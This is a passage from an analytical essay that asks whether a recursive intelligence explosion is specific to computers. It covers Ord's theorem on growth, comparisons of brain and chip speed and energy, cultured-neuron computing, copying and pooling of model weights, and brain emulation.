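The gains must also meet a condition, but it is surprisingly weak. They can shrink, as long as their sum grows without limit. Gains of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on meet this condition, but gains of 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on don't, because their total never exceeds 2. By Ord's theorem, capability becomes infinite at a finite date if and only if both conditions hold, so that the generation times have a finite sum and the gains have an infinite one.

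Whether a loop has a singularity is a very poor guide to how fast it would change anything in practice, as two examples from Ord show. In the first, the *n*th round takes 1/*n* years and multiplies capability, A, by 2^A. Starting from 1, capability reaches 2, 8, 2,048 and then a number with 620 digits, all within 25 months, but it never becomes infinite. In the second, the *n*th round takes 1/*n*^1.01 years and adds only 1/*n*. Capability becomes infinite after about a century, but after 13 years and a million rounds it has risen by only about 14.

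The theorem matters more for how people interpret evidence. When rounds take time, accelerating growth normally doesn't lead to a singularity. If a measure of AI capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, someone using dA/dt = kA^r would predict a singularity, because accelerating growth always leads to one in that equation.

### Solomonoff's series and the floor

Ord's main example of shrinking generation times is a simplified version of Solomonoff's 1985 model. It gives the same series as Yudkowsky's 1996 argument, in which computing speed doubles after two years, then after one more year, then after another six months, and so on, so that the whole series takes four years.

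Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, assumed that the cost of computing halves every four years if the community of computer scientists stays the same size, and falls proportionately faster if the community grows. A fixed yearly budget adds artificial scientists to the community, and buys more of them each year as computing gets cheaper. If the budget at first buys machines equal to a tenth of the human community each year, the equations make the community infinite after about 11 years. With ten times the money it takes 4.6 years, and with a tenth of the money 21.5. A hundredfold difference in spending changes the time by a factor of less than five, because most of the growth comes from the feedback between the size of the community and the cost of computing. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations would break down, but still expected the community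 to grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years.

A minimum generation time stops the four-year series from reaching infinity. If no doubling can take less than three months, the first four doublings take 24, 12, 6 and 3 months, and every later one takes 3. After 48 months, when the unrestricted series would reach infinity, speed has increased 32-fold. From then on it grows exponentially, by a factor of 16 a year. Growth is still fast, with speed over 500 million times its starting level after ten years.

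Ord thinks floors of this kind are very likely. Some loops in AI development take only seconds, as when a model redesigns its scaffold, the software that manages its tools and instructions. But these improvements soon run out if the model itself never changes. Developing better methods of pretraining, the initial training on huge amounts of data, takes months. Developing a successor to extreme-ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the finest patterns on chips, would take decades. Automation could shorten all these loops considerably, but probably not to zero. Growth might then accelerate while AI takes over the research, settle into a faster exponential once the loops are as short as they can be, and finally level off.

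Training time has been the most studied of these delays. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) assumes that AI has taken over all AI research, and starts from a central guess that software efficiency must double five times, a 32-fold improvement, before the pace of progress doubles. For the whole cycle to go twice as fast, training must also take half as long. Developers can halve training time by using a sixth doubling to train an equally capable model faster, instead of a better model in the same time. The pace of progress then takes six doublings of efficiency to double instead of five, so progress still accelerates, but more gradually.

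The delay is longer if training runs are still long when the explosion begins. In one of Forethought's simulations, software reaches infinity in 5 months if improvements take effect at once, 10 months if the first training run lasts 30 days, and 16 months if it lasts 100 days. These models are rough, and training time can shrink indefinitely in them, which Ord considers unrealistic. Still, the results suggest that long training runs could delay acceleration by many months but wouldn't prevent it on their own.

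### The choice of measure

Whether growth looks linear, exponential or faster can depend on the scale used to measure it. A 2018 blog post from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy used computer chess to argue against an intelligence explosion. Chess programs' Elo ratings, the standard measure of playing strength, rose roughly linearly for more than 30 years, while computing power and the quality of algorithms grew exponentially. The post argued that if designing machines is like playing chess, machine intelligence would grow barely faster than linearly.

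Elo, however, is a logarithmic scale. An advantage of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time, and each further 100 points multiplies the odds of winning by about 1.8. Ord points out that the linear growth in Elo is therefore exponential growth in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. The same programs have a growth exponent of 0 when measured in Elo and 1 when measured in odds.

This answers only part of the objection, because neither Elo nor odds measures how much a better machine would speed up the design of the next one. A useful scale for studying a feedback loop would define doubled capability by its effect on research, such as doing the work of twice as many researchers. Partly for this reason, models of AI research often use efficiency, although efficiency leaves out abilities that no number of existing researchers would have.

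The distinction between finite and infinite growth is less sensitive to the scale of measurement. If a quantity becomes infinite on some date, so does its logarithm. But a quantity with an upper limit can be converted into one that becomes infinite. When a machine's reliability reaches 100%, for example, its average time between failures can go to infinity without anything extraordinary happening. Ord gives the same warning about the "time horizon" measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, so an infinite one would mean perfect reliability on those kinds of task, not infinite intelligence.

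Choosing a measure is even harder when comparing substrates, because each usually has its own: test scores for people, output for economies, and benchmarks or computing efficiency for AI. A straight line in IQ and a steep curve in computing efficiency could reflect very different rates of progress, or similar rates measured on different scales.

### Three loops compared

A simple example avoids that problem by assuming a common measure. Three loops each improve capability by 20% per cycle. A cycle takes 25 years in the first loop, about a human generation; five years in the second, perhaps the time needed to reform an institution; and six months in the third, perhaps the time needed to develop a new generation of AI.

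| Time per cycle | Cycles in 50 years | Capability after 50 years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 years | 2 | 1.4 |
| 5 years | 10 | 6.2 |
| 6 months | 100 | 83 million |

None of the loops accelerates, since the gain and the cycle time stay the same. Their results differ only because some compound more often than others, and those results are sensitive to the exact cycle time. Forethought put the gap between new frontier models in 2025 at one to two years, and an 18-month loop would reach only about 410.

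Assuming equal gains per cycle favors the fast loop, because a 25-year cycle may allow far more improvement than a six-month one. But to keep up with the six-month loop, the 25-year loop would have to multiply capability by about 9,100 in each cycle.

A faster loop can lose its advantage entirely if its gains shrink with each cycle. Suppose the half-yearly loop starts with a gain of 20%, and each gain is a tenth smaller than the one before, so that the second is 18% and the third 16.2%. Capability then levels off at about 6.7 times its starting level. If the five-year loop's gains stay at 20%, it overtakes the half-yearly loop after 55 years.

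Loops can also differ in how far their cycles can shorten. If each cycle took a tenth less time than the last, indefinitely, the 25-year loop would complete infinitely many cycles in 250 years and the half-yearly loop in five. But a loop that depends on children growing up cannot shorten for long. If its minimum cycle time is 18 years, it reaches that minimum within five cycles. A half-yearly loop with a minimum of one month could keep shortening for 17 cycles and end up six times as fast. Adults who edited their own genes, as Pearce proposes, would not have to wait for children to grow up, but their cycles would still be limited by how long it takes to make an edit safely and see its effects.

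Finally, each loop may have its own ceiling. Some of the limits Ord lists would apply to any substrate. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world and could not predict a chaotic system far ahead. Other limits are specific to one way of building minds. The best possible silicon chip or neural network, for example, might fall well short of what physics allows. Chalmers argues that brains have limits of this sort too.

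A long cycle delays growth, but a ceiling limits how far it can go. If all three loops could reach 1,000 times their starting level, the half-yearly loop would get there in 19 years, the five-year loop in 190 and the 25-year loop in 950. Computers would then be unique only in how soon they reached that level. But if brains or institutions ran out of improvements at twice their starting level, they could never reach it, however much time they had.

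## Speed, size and energy of brains and chips

The most familiar reason to expect short cycles in computers is the speed of their parts. In a passage that AI Impacts reprints, Bostrom says that a neuron sends at most about 200 signals a second, while a modern microprocessor's clock ticks about 2 billion times a second (2 GHz), ten million times as fast. The difference in how fast signals travel between parts is almost as large. Impulses move along axons, the fibres that connect neurons, at 120 metres a second or less, while optical links between processors can approach the speed of light, 300 million metres a second.

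Bostrom argues that slow signals limit how big a brain can be and still work as a single unit. If a signal must get from any part to any other and back within 10 milliseconds, and it travels at 120 metres a second, no two parts can be more than 60 centimetres apart. The brain then has to fit into a ball of about 0.11 cubic metres. An electronic system could meet the same requirement at the size of a dwarf planet.

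Human brains occupy about 1.3 litres, and a brain at this limit would be more than 80 times as large. The skull and the body's energy supply restrict brain size before this limit does. Size alone doesn't determine intelligence, since sperm whales have brains about five times as large as ours.

### Why the clock ratio misleads

Chips run ten million times as fast as neurons, but this ratio overstates how much faster a computer thinks than a person, because it leaves out how many parts are working at once. Bostrom estimates that anything a brain does in under a second can involve little more than a hundred sequential steps. But the brain has almost 100 billion neurons available for each step.

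In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2020) estimated how much computing power would match the whole brain. His main method starts from the brain's 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between neurons. He thinks each neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times a second on average, so 10^13 to 10^15 signals reach synapses every second. Allowing 1 to 100 arithmetic operations per signal gives 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second. After considering other methods, he thought it more likely than not that 10^15 operations a second would be enough, given the right software, and less than 10% likely that more than 10^21 would be needed.

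At the time, an AI chip costing about $10,000 could perform up to 10^14 operations a second, a tenth of his best guess for the brain, even though its clock ran millions of times faster than a neuron fires. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar grows 1.5-fold a year. At that rate, $10,000 would buy about eleven times as much computing power in 2026, roughly matching his best guess for the brain.

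That figure is very uncertain. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists estimates from Anders Sandberg and Bostrom for emulating a brain, which range from 10^18 operations a second to simulate firing neurons to 10^25 to include the cells' chemistry. Reproducing how a brain works may take far more computing than matching what it can do.

Reading and writing speeds give a more direct comparison between AI models and people. Genewein and colleagues note that models can take in several books in seconds. A person reading 240 words a minute needs about seven hours for a book of 100,000 words, so a model that takes in three such books in ten seconds reads about 7,500 times as fast. Models write more slowly than they read, because they can process an existing text all at once but must produce a new one piece by piece, with each piece depending on those before it. Commercial models typically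 write tens to hundreds of words a second, while a person speaks two or three, so the models are roughly ten to a hundred times as fast. Even this may overstate how much faster they think, since a model can write pages of working on a problem that a person solves at a glance.

The difference between reading and writing is an example of a general limit on how much parallel processing can speed up a task. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, points out that recent gains in computing power have come increasingly from running more processors in parallel. By Amdahl's law, if processors can share a fraction *f* of a task, *n* of them complete it 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*) times as fast as one. When *f* is 95%, a thousand processors are about 20 times as fast as one, and a million are hardly any faster than a thousand.

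People face the same problem. *Superintelligence 5*, a guide to a chapter of Bostrom's book, observes that someone who worked ten times as fast would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching side by side would find it only a bit sooner than one person would. Sotala suggests that extra processors could still help by letting a mind follow more trains of thought at once, somewhat like a larger working memory. Human working memory holds only four or five items.

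### What brains do better

A human brain runs on about 20 watts. Genewein and colleagues describe AI infrastructure on the scale of a gigawatt, enough to power 50 million brains. But a data centre of that size trains new models and runs many copies of existing ones, so it is not a single mind.

The power needed for one mind is harder to compare because estimates differ widely. In Scientific American's *Human neurons on a chip learned to play Doom*, the engineer Feng Guo estimates that an AI system with the brain's computing power would need at least 20 megawatts, a million times as much as a brain. Carlsmith's best guess of 10^15 operations a second implies a much smaller gap. Ten of the chips he used for comparison would provide that and draw about 3,000 watts, 150 times as much as a brain. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity for those chips would cost 30 cents an hour, far less than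 a researcher's wage, while electricity for Guo's system would cost at least $2,000 an hour, far more than that wage.

Brains also learn from much less data than large language models do. Children have heard perhaps 100 million words by their early teens, whereas developers have trained models on more than ten trillion, over 100,000 times as many. The comparison somewhat favors brains, because the models learn about far more subjects than any child. Children also learn by seeing, touching and trying things out, and evolution has prepared their brains for the task. But the gap is so large that these differences may not explain all of it.

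Limited communication may even have helped people learn to think in abstractions. Genewein and colleagues describe the computer scientist Neil Lawrence's argument that people take in and give out information so slowly that they have to form compact models of the world and of one another. Machines with much faster connections may have less need for such models. AI systems do learn many human abstractions from human writing, but Genewein and colleagues consider it unclear whether that is enough.

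Whether these weaknesses would slow an intelligence explosion or only make it more expensive depends partly on how much developers can spend. In the model of automated research based on Jones's equation, computing power affects the speed of progress but not the growth exponent. If each AI researcher needs a hundred times as much power as expected, a fixed supply can run only a hundredth as many. With λ at 0.6, progress then starts out about 16 times slower. Growth still accelerates because the exponent is still 1.2, but progress that would have taken two years takes about 32. Developers could avoid the delay by buying more chips and electricity, as long as they can get them.

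Learning from a lot of data takes mainly computing power if a computer can generate the data itself. Carlsmith mentions that AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, trained on about 5 million games of Go. Someone who played five games a day for 50 years would get through only about 91,000. But AlphaGo Zero played against itself and finished in three days. Without a good simulation, a learner that needed many more drug trials or crop harvests than a person does would have to run more of them at once or wait longer. Poor data efficiency would therefore matter least in research on software, where tests can be quick, and most in research on the physical world.

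### Neurons as computers

If neurons are what make brains so energy-efficient, another option is to use them outside the brain. The best-known attempt is DishBrain, by the Australian company Cortical Labs and university researchers. Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues connected cultured neurons to a simplified version of the video game Pong (*In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, 2022). The cells came from mouse embryos or human stem cells, with about a million on each chip, according to *Playing Brains*.

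Eight electrodes stimulated the cells at a place and frequency that depended on the ball's position. Software measured activity in other areas of the chip and moved the paddle up or down accordingly. The cells received a brief, regular burst of pulses when the paddle hit the ball and four seconds of random stimulation when it missed. The researchers expected the cells to adopt patterns of activity that avoided the random stimulation, in line with a theory by the neuroscientist Karl Friston that nervous systems act to make their surroundings more predictable.

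Over 20-minute sessions, rallies became longer with both mouse and human cells, but not with chips that had no cells, a paddle that moved at random, or cultures that received no information about the ball. In another experiment, performance improved during sessions only when the cells received both kinds of feedback, so stimulation that signalled the ball's position was not enough on its own. But those cultures did not improve significantly from day to day over three days.

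Kagan and colleagues called the cells sentient, meaning "responsive to sensory impressions", a much weaker condition than having feelings. In *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (2023), a group of 30 researchers including Balci and Ben Hamed challenged the claim that the cells had displayed intelligent and sentient behaviour. The neuroscientist Tara Spires-Jones, in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study in which human and mouse neurons* (2022), thought the experiment was sound but described the results as simple circuit responses. These objections are more about what to call the behaviour than whether the cells' activity changed.

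Kagan and colleagues also suggested that general intelligence might arrive in living neurons before it arrived in conventional AI. That looks much less likely now. Cortical Labs sells the CL1, a machine that keeps about 800,000 neurons alive for up to six months. Scientific American reports that in a 2026 demonstration, 200,000 neurons played the shooting game Doom clumsily, and their character died often. The neurons worked with a standard learning algorithm, and Buntz (2026), in *The neurons playing Doom are actually testing a theory of intelligence*, found a warning in the developer's notes that this algorithm might learn to play without relying on the cells.

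*Embodied Neurocomputation* (Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence of learning. The researchers used 26 cultures to steer a simulated agent towards food on a six-by-six grid. The cells received one of three signals, depending on where the smell of food was strongest. Of the 1,296 ways of delivering the signals tested over 4,000 hours, 12 consistently led to learning. Chips without cells did not learn, and the best settings also worked with other cultures.

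After 150 steps, the best results from the cultures were 18% to 25% higher than those of a DQN, a standard type of program that learns by trial and error. The program needed at least four times as much practice to catch up. But it was very small, with a single hidden layer of eight artificial neurons. With up to 200 times as much practice, it reached about 75% of the maximum score.

The cultures learned from less data, but not in less time. With the best settings, each step took two to four seconds and the feedback after it lasted twice as long, so 150 steps took at least 15 minutes. An ordinary computer could run such a small program through four times as many steps in seconds.

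The cultures did not match the brain's energy efficiency either. Zhou and colleagues found that each CL1 used a median of 22.7 watts, slightly more than an entire brain. Even with 800,000 neurons in the machine, that is over 100,000 times as much power per neuron as the brain uses. The figure includes the equipment that keeps the cells alive and communicates with them, which more neurons might be able to share in larger cultures.

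In October 2026 Cortical Labs announced HIVE, a system of 15 linked CL1s. Thompson reports in *Living computers forge a 'hive mind' and work together to outsmart AI* (2026) that linking the CL1s improved their performance and resilience on learning tasks. According to WATTBA's *Vijftien computers met menselijke hersencellen werken samen en presteren beter dan één* (2026), the system also beat a common AI program in early tests, but these results are preliminary and come from the company itself.

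Other researchers work with organoids, small balls of tissue grown from stem cells. McRae (2026), in *Lab-grown brains can now read Braille and guide robot dogs*, reports that the combined responses of several organoids identified Braille characters with up to 83% accuracy. The original paper, *Encoding tactile stimuli for Braille recognition with organoids*, presents the experiment as a test of getting information in and out of the tissue, not of learning.

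### Would more neurons remove the skull's limits?

Neurons in a dish don't have to fit inside a skull, and engineers can keep adding dishes. If electronic links connect the dishes, Bostrom's limit of 0.11 cubic metres applies to each dish, not to the whole system. HIVE is a small example, and IO+'s *World's first data center rack with living neurons unveiled* (2026) reports a larger one in Singapore, a server rack with 16 million human neurons. A human brain has more than 5,000 times as many. Bloomberg's *Human Brain Cells Run New Data Centers in Singapore, Melbourne* (2026) describes the technology as years or decades away from challenging conventional chips.

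Growing one large piece of tissue is harder than adding dishes, because without blood vessels the cells in the middle run short of oxygen. Communication is also a problem, because flat electrodes reach only the neurons near an organoid's surface, according to the review *Real-time sensing-integrated organoid-on-a-chip platforms*. Zhou and colleagues had 60 electrodes for as many as 200,000 neurons. Adding neurons does little good if most of them can exchange information with the rest of the system only through so few electrodes.

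Time is also a constraint. Zhou and colleagues needed about 90 days to turn stem cells into mature neurons. Organoids can last much longer than the cells in a CL1, and Tangermann (2026) reports in *We Are Admittedly Creeped Out by These Chunks of Human Brain Matter* that scientists have kept some alive for five years. But when a culture dies, whatever it has learned is lost, whereas people can copy a trained program.

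Cultured neurons might benefit more from better wiring than from extra cells. King's College London's *Bioengineered neuronal 'circuit board' mimics conditions of the human brain* (2026) describes BioConNet, a system that lets scientists connect cultured neurons into circuits of their choice. These circuits could have some of the organisation that a random layer of cells lacks, though the neurons would still be as slow as those in a brain.

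None of these systems has the feedback that an intelligence explosion requires. Zhou and colleagues used optimisation software on ordinary computers to find their 12 settings, and the cells contributed only their test scores to the search. A much larger culture might one day help design its successor, but for now improvements in living computers come from people and electronics.

### Being fast and getting faster

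A machine that thinks a hundred times as fast as a person has an advantage in every round of improvement, but the advantage need not grow. In the equation dA/dt = kA^r, the extra speed multiplies k by 100, so progress that would have taken 200 years takes two. It leaves the growth exponent, r, unchanged, and if r is below 1, the percentage growth rate still falls as A rises. High speed therefore supports the claim that only computers could have an intelligence explosion within years, but it does not show that only computers could ever have one.

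To make growth accelerate, hardware has to keep improving, and some of its advantages have much more room for this than others:

| Advantage of electronic hardware | Can people keep extending it? |
|---|---|
| Signal speed | No, because nothing travels faster than light |
| Clock speed | Not much so far; most processors have run at a few GHz for about 20 years |
| Computing power per dollar | Yes, by about 1.5 times a year for six decades |
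| Number of processors | Yes, as long as there are enough chips and electricity |
| Memory | Yes, by adding more of it |

Chips' ten-million-fold advantage in clock speed and 2.5-million-fold advantage in signal speed are mostly one-time gains. The improvement in cost has mattered more over time. If computing power per dollar increases by a factor of 1.5 each year, it grows about 37 billion-fold in 60 years. By comparison, evolution took millions of years to make human brains about three and a half times the size of chimpanzees'. Engineers could also keep adding dishes of neurons, but they have no comparable record of making neurons cheaper or faster.

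Cheaper computing doesn't automatically produce the speed explosion that Yudkowsky described, in which each doubling takes less time than the last. Sotala expects such a process to continue until it meets a bottleneck, such as the time needed to build the computers. It could slow earlier under Amdahl's law, because adding processors speeds up only the work that can run in parallel. Suppose each doubling comes from adding processors, and only 95% of the designers' work can run in parallel. If the first doubling takes 24 months, the next takes about 12.6 instead of 12, and no later doubling can take less than 1.2 months. At that limit, computing power would grow about a thousandfold a year, provided that factories could build the new machines that quickly.

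## Copying minds and pooling what they learn

A new computer can do expert work as soon as someone loads a trained model onto it. By contrast, each new human brain starts out helpless and remembers nothing of what its parents learned, as Bostrom notes in a passage that AI Impacts reprints. Sotala says it takes two to three decades before a child can do productive work. A copied model knows everything the original knew, and Genewein and colleagues point out that this can include an AI's memory of its own experiences. For example, an AI agent halfway through a project could be copied to make a hundred agents, each able to continue from that point.

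Automated research can accelerate in the model based on Jones's equation partly because of this, since newly added AI researchers need no training.

### Mortal and immortal computation

In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton attributes the difference to how a machine stores what it has learned. A neural network's knowledge is in its weights, the numbers that set how strongly each artificial neuron affects the others. A digital computer stores these numbers exactly, so another computer can run the same model. Hinton calls such a model immortal because engineers could restart it from one surviving copy of its weights, even if every machine running it broke down.

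*Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (2024) adds that immortality depends on a shared standard, the instruction set architecture, which specifies what each instruction to a processor must do. Manufacturers can build very different circuits as long as they all follow it.

Computation is mortal when what a machine learns works only on that machine and is lost when the machine fails. The brain's computation is mortal because the strength of a synapse matters only in combination with the particular neurons around it. A list of one person's synapse strengths would be useless to anyone else, even if surgeons could install them. People have to pass on what they know by teaching instead. The pupil observes what the teacher says and does, and gradually learns to do something similar.

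Running a model that can be copied to any digital chip takes extra energy. A digital chip multiplies two numbers by switching many transistors fully on or off. An analogue chip can apply a voltage to a component and measure the current, which equals the voltage times the component's conductance. This can take far less power, but no two components are exactly alike. Hinton suggests letting each chip learn to use its own quirks, which would also make precise manufacturing less important, but the learned settings would then suit only that chip. Also, no training method yet found for analogue hardware scales nearly as well as backpropagation, the usual way to train neural networks.

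### Ten bits a second

Human teaching is slow partly because people communicate slowly. Christophe Coupé and colleagues recorded ten native speakers of each of 17 languages reading short texts aloud. They multiplied syllables per second by the information in each syllable, counting a syllable as less informative if the one before it made it easy to predict. Spanish speakers produced more syllables per second than Vietnamese speakers, but each syllable carried less information. According to CNRS's *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates* (2019), speakers of all the languages conveyed roughly 39 bits per second, where one bit is enough to choose between two equally likely possibilities.

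Human behaviour in general may be slower still. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that people take in or act on about 10 bits per second in tasks from typing to video games. A good typist, for example, produces ten characters a second, and each carries only about one bit because English is so predictable. By the same reasoning, someone listening to English takes in about 13 bits per second. This is a third of Coupé's figure, at least partly because it accounts for everything the listener can predict from context, not just from the previous syllable.

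Slow speech and hand movements don't seem to be the main limit on how fast people process information. In one record-breaking blindfolded solve of a Rubik's cube, the player studied the cube for 5.5 seconds before putting on the blindfold. A cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, so the player took in about 65 bits, or about 12 bits per second, without having to express them at the same time.

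The weights of a large model are an enormous amount of data by comparison. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, reports that the weights of Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released for anyone to download, take up 1.56 terabytes. The table shows how long it would take to send them without a break:

| Channel | Bits per second | Time to send Kimi K3's weights |
|---|---|---|
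| Typing | 10 | 40,000 years |
| Speech | 39 | 10,000 years |
| Home internet connection | 100 million | 35 hours |
| Fast link between machines in a data centre | 400 billion | 31 seconds |

Using many links at once is even faster. In *fabric-lib*, Licker, Hu and colleagues (2025) updated the weights of trillion-parameter models across machines in 1.3 seconds.

The table exaggerates the gap in useful knowledge. The estimates for speech and typing leave out predictable information, while the file size includes any redundancy in the weights. But even if only a thousandth of the file were useful, reading that part aloud would take ten years.

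Bandwidth is also only part of the problem. Bostrom cites an estimate that an adult brain stores about a billion bits. A person talking nonstop could convey that many in ten months, yet an education takes far longer. A computer can overwrite its memory directly, while a brain has to work out how to change in response to what it hears. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) raises a similar doubt about brain–computer interfaces. Extra electrodes can carry more signals, but the brain may not form new thoughts and decisions correspondingly faster.

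### The price of one more expert

Sotala cites a 2010 estimate that raising a child in the United States costs $216,000 to $252,000 over 18 years. Training an expert takes more years and more money, and most of this expense recurs for each additional expert.

Developers also spend heavily on training a model, but they don't have to retrain it for each copy. If training cost $1 billion, that would come to $1,000 per copy with a million copies running, or $100 per copy with ten million.

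Running the copies still costs money. Willison found seven companies already offering Kimi K3, most of them charging $15 per million tokens of output, where a token is a word or part of a word. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) lists Kimi K3's output speed as 32.9. If that is in tokens per second, an hour of continuous writing would cost about $1.80. At that rate, the cost of raising one child would cover about 14 years of nonstop output, not counting the $3 charged for every million tokens the model reads. This comparison doesn't show that the model is as useful as a person.

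The first copy on a new set of machines costs much more than the next. Kimi K3's weights alone would fill 20 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Once loaded, the weights can serve many conversations at once, so adding a worker may only mean starting another conversation. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* reports that the model uses only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token, which reduces the computing needed per conversation.

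These costs are falling quickly. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls by a factor of at least four each year. At that rate, work that costs $1,000 today would cost about $16 in three years.

Copying also lets a new model start from what an older one has learned. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, is Kimi K3 with further training. In *JFinBench* (2026), which tests models on recent Japanese financial exams, K3.1 Pro scored 3.5 points higher than K3, which is the same size. Children don't inherit their parents' knowledge, so even a child of two accountants has to learn bookkeeping from the beginning.

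### How identical copies learn together

Identical models can also combine what they learn from different experiences. Suppose *n* copies start with the same weights, *w*, and each works on different examples. Each copy calculates a gradient, *g*, which shows how to change the weights to reduce its errors. All of them then adopt the same new weights:

w_new = w − η(g₁ + g₂ + … + g_n)/n

The number η sets the size of the change. If the copies have equal numbers of examples, the result is the same as if one model had been trained on all the examples before making that change. Hinton argues that this is why chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person. Students who read different books can't average the resulting changes in their brains, so they have to tell each other what they read.

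Adding copies speeds up learning only up to a point. With random examples, the error in the average gradient shrinks only with the square root of the number of copies, so averaging over 10,000 copies makes the gradient about 100 times as accurate as one copy's. The model still makes only one change to its weights. Pooling is most useful when the copies explore things that one model would never have time to see.

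Developers already use a form of pooling in reinforcement learning, in which models learn from the results of their own attempts. Many copies of a model try tasks, a separate group of machines calculates one update from all their attempts, and the copies receive the new weights. Transferring the weights can slow this process. Jiang, Hsia and colleagues (2026) report in *WeightBridge* that chips in one working system spent up to 27% of their time waiting for weights.

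Preparing the data can cause more of the delay than sending it. In *FlashNext-RL* (2026), moving 260 gigabytes to six groups of chips took 15 to 18 seconds, but sending the data over the network took only about 0.7 seconds for each receiving machine. The rest of the time was mainly spent gathering, converting and loading the weights. Better software can shorten this work. In one experiment by Jiang and colleagues, a coding agent added their transfer software to an existing training system in under 30 minutes and made transfers 20 times as fast.

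### Light, genes and books

Copying what a machine has learned depends more on exact digital storage than on electronics. If an electronic chip computed with analogue signals and learned to rely on its own irregularities, engineers couldn't simply load its knowledge onto another chip. But they could copy the weights of a machine that computed with pulses of light as easily as any other file, provided it stored those weights as exact 0s and 1s.

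But the contents of the digital code also matter. DNA is digital, and identical twins start with almost the same sequence, yet each has to learn to read. Their genes contain instructions for building a brain, not the knowledge the brain later acquires. Books are digital too, but printing a thousand copies of a medical textbook does not produce a thousand doctors. Copying an expert requires code that contains the expert's learned abilities and another machine that can run it.

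The analogue chip may not be completely mortal either. Engineers could feed it millions of test signals, record its responses and adjust a second chip until it responded in nearly the same way. Because the chips are fast, this might take far less time than teaching a person. The copy would be imperfect, though, and errors could build up in copies of copies. Analogue computers might therefore be easier to copy than brains but harder to copy than digital computers.

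### A human mind in software

Brain emulation would allow a cleaner comparison between substrates, because it would move the human design from neurons to a computer. An emulated engineer would have the same talents and bad habits as the original. But people could run the emulation faster, store a backup and make a thousand copies who all remembered the same training. Sotala also describes how an emulation could work until it got tired, and a copy saved when it was fresh could then take over.

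Emulations might not be able to pool what they learned. Bostrom argues that exchanging memories requires a standard format, which the first emulations would lack. Copies of one person would start with the same wiring, but averaging the later changes in their synapses might not produce a working mind. If it didn't, a thousand emulated engineers who worked on different projects for a year would have to explain their discoveries to one another, though they could talk much faster than we do.

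Copying alone could still transform the economy. Hanson argues, in Sotala's summary, that employers would copy whichever mind would do a job for the lowest wage. If an emulated accountant earned $50 an hour and the hardware cost $2 an hour, making another accountant would be very profitable. The supply of accountants would grow until their wage fell to about $2 an hour. Hanson expects many billions of emulations to live in the space of a skyscraper, individually poor but together controlling great wealth.

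This argument holds even if emulations are no more intelligent than people. The labour supply would grow as fast as manufacturers could make computers, instead of as fast as people could raise children. If better software also let the same chips run more emulated researchers, the growth exponent would rise just as it does with AI researchers, from 0.6 to 1.2 in the earlier example. Moving minds onto computers could therefore make progress accelerate without any improvement in the design of the mind.

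Progress through emulation might not accelerate for long. Programmers can make an emulation more efficient only until they have removed all the unnecessary computation, because they still have to reproduce how the brain works, whereas AI developers can replace the method entirely. Emulations may also need far more computing than other AI systems. Sandberg and Bostrom's lowest estimate, for simulating firing neurons, is a thousand times Carlsmith's best guess for matching what the brain can do. On those figures, hardware that could run a million human-level AI systems could run only a thousand emulations.

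### Emulation in 2026

Nobody is close to emulating a human brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) estimates that fewer than 500 people work directly on the goal. Under the report's definition, an emulation must reproduce the processes inside a brain as well as the resulting behaviour. A language model trained on someone's diary, for example, might imitate the writer well, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary didn't mention, it would probably invent an answer. An accurate emulation would either remember the event or report that it didn't.

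Scientists have made the most progress in mapping how neurons connect. They have complete maps of adult fruit-fly brains, including the one described in Google Research's *A connectomics milestone mapping the complete male fruit fly brain*. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that mapping costs have fallen from $16,500 per neuron for a tiny worm to about $100 for young zebrafish. At $100 each, mapping the almost 100 billion neurons in a human brain would still cost nearly $10 trillion, and mammals' neurons are larger and harder to trace.

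A map also doesn't show how each neuron behaves. No method has yet recorded every electrical spike from more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once. Researchers have run simulations at nearly the scale of a human brain, but these used much simpler neurons and lacked the data to match a particular person's brain.

A dispute over a fruit fly shows how hard it is to tell whether a brain has been uploaded. Carboncopies reports that in March 2026 the chief executive of the start-up Eon Systems seemed to confirm that the company had uploaded one. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* describes a model with over 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses that controlled a virtual body. *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* reports that neuroscientists objected, asking among other things how the brain could control the body when the model seemed to have no equivalent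 of a spinal cord.

*The digital sphinx* challenged the claim with a deliberately absurd experiment. It combined a model of a worm's brain with a simulated fly's body and used reinforcement learning to train the combination to move convincingly. Lifelike movement is therefore weak evidence that a simulated brain works like the original. For now, emulation is useful for separating the effects of substrate from those of design, but it isn't a serious competitor to AI.

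### A thousand copies of the same mistake

If a thousand copies of one expert all miss the same things, they are less useful than a thousand different experts. Suppose one reviewer overlooks a flaw in an experiment 10% of the time. Three such reviewers would all overlook it only 0.1% of the time if their mistakes were independent, but 10% of the time if their mistakes were identical.

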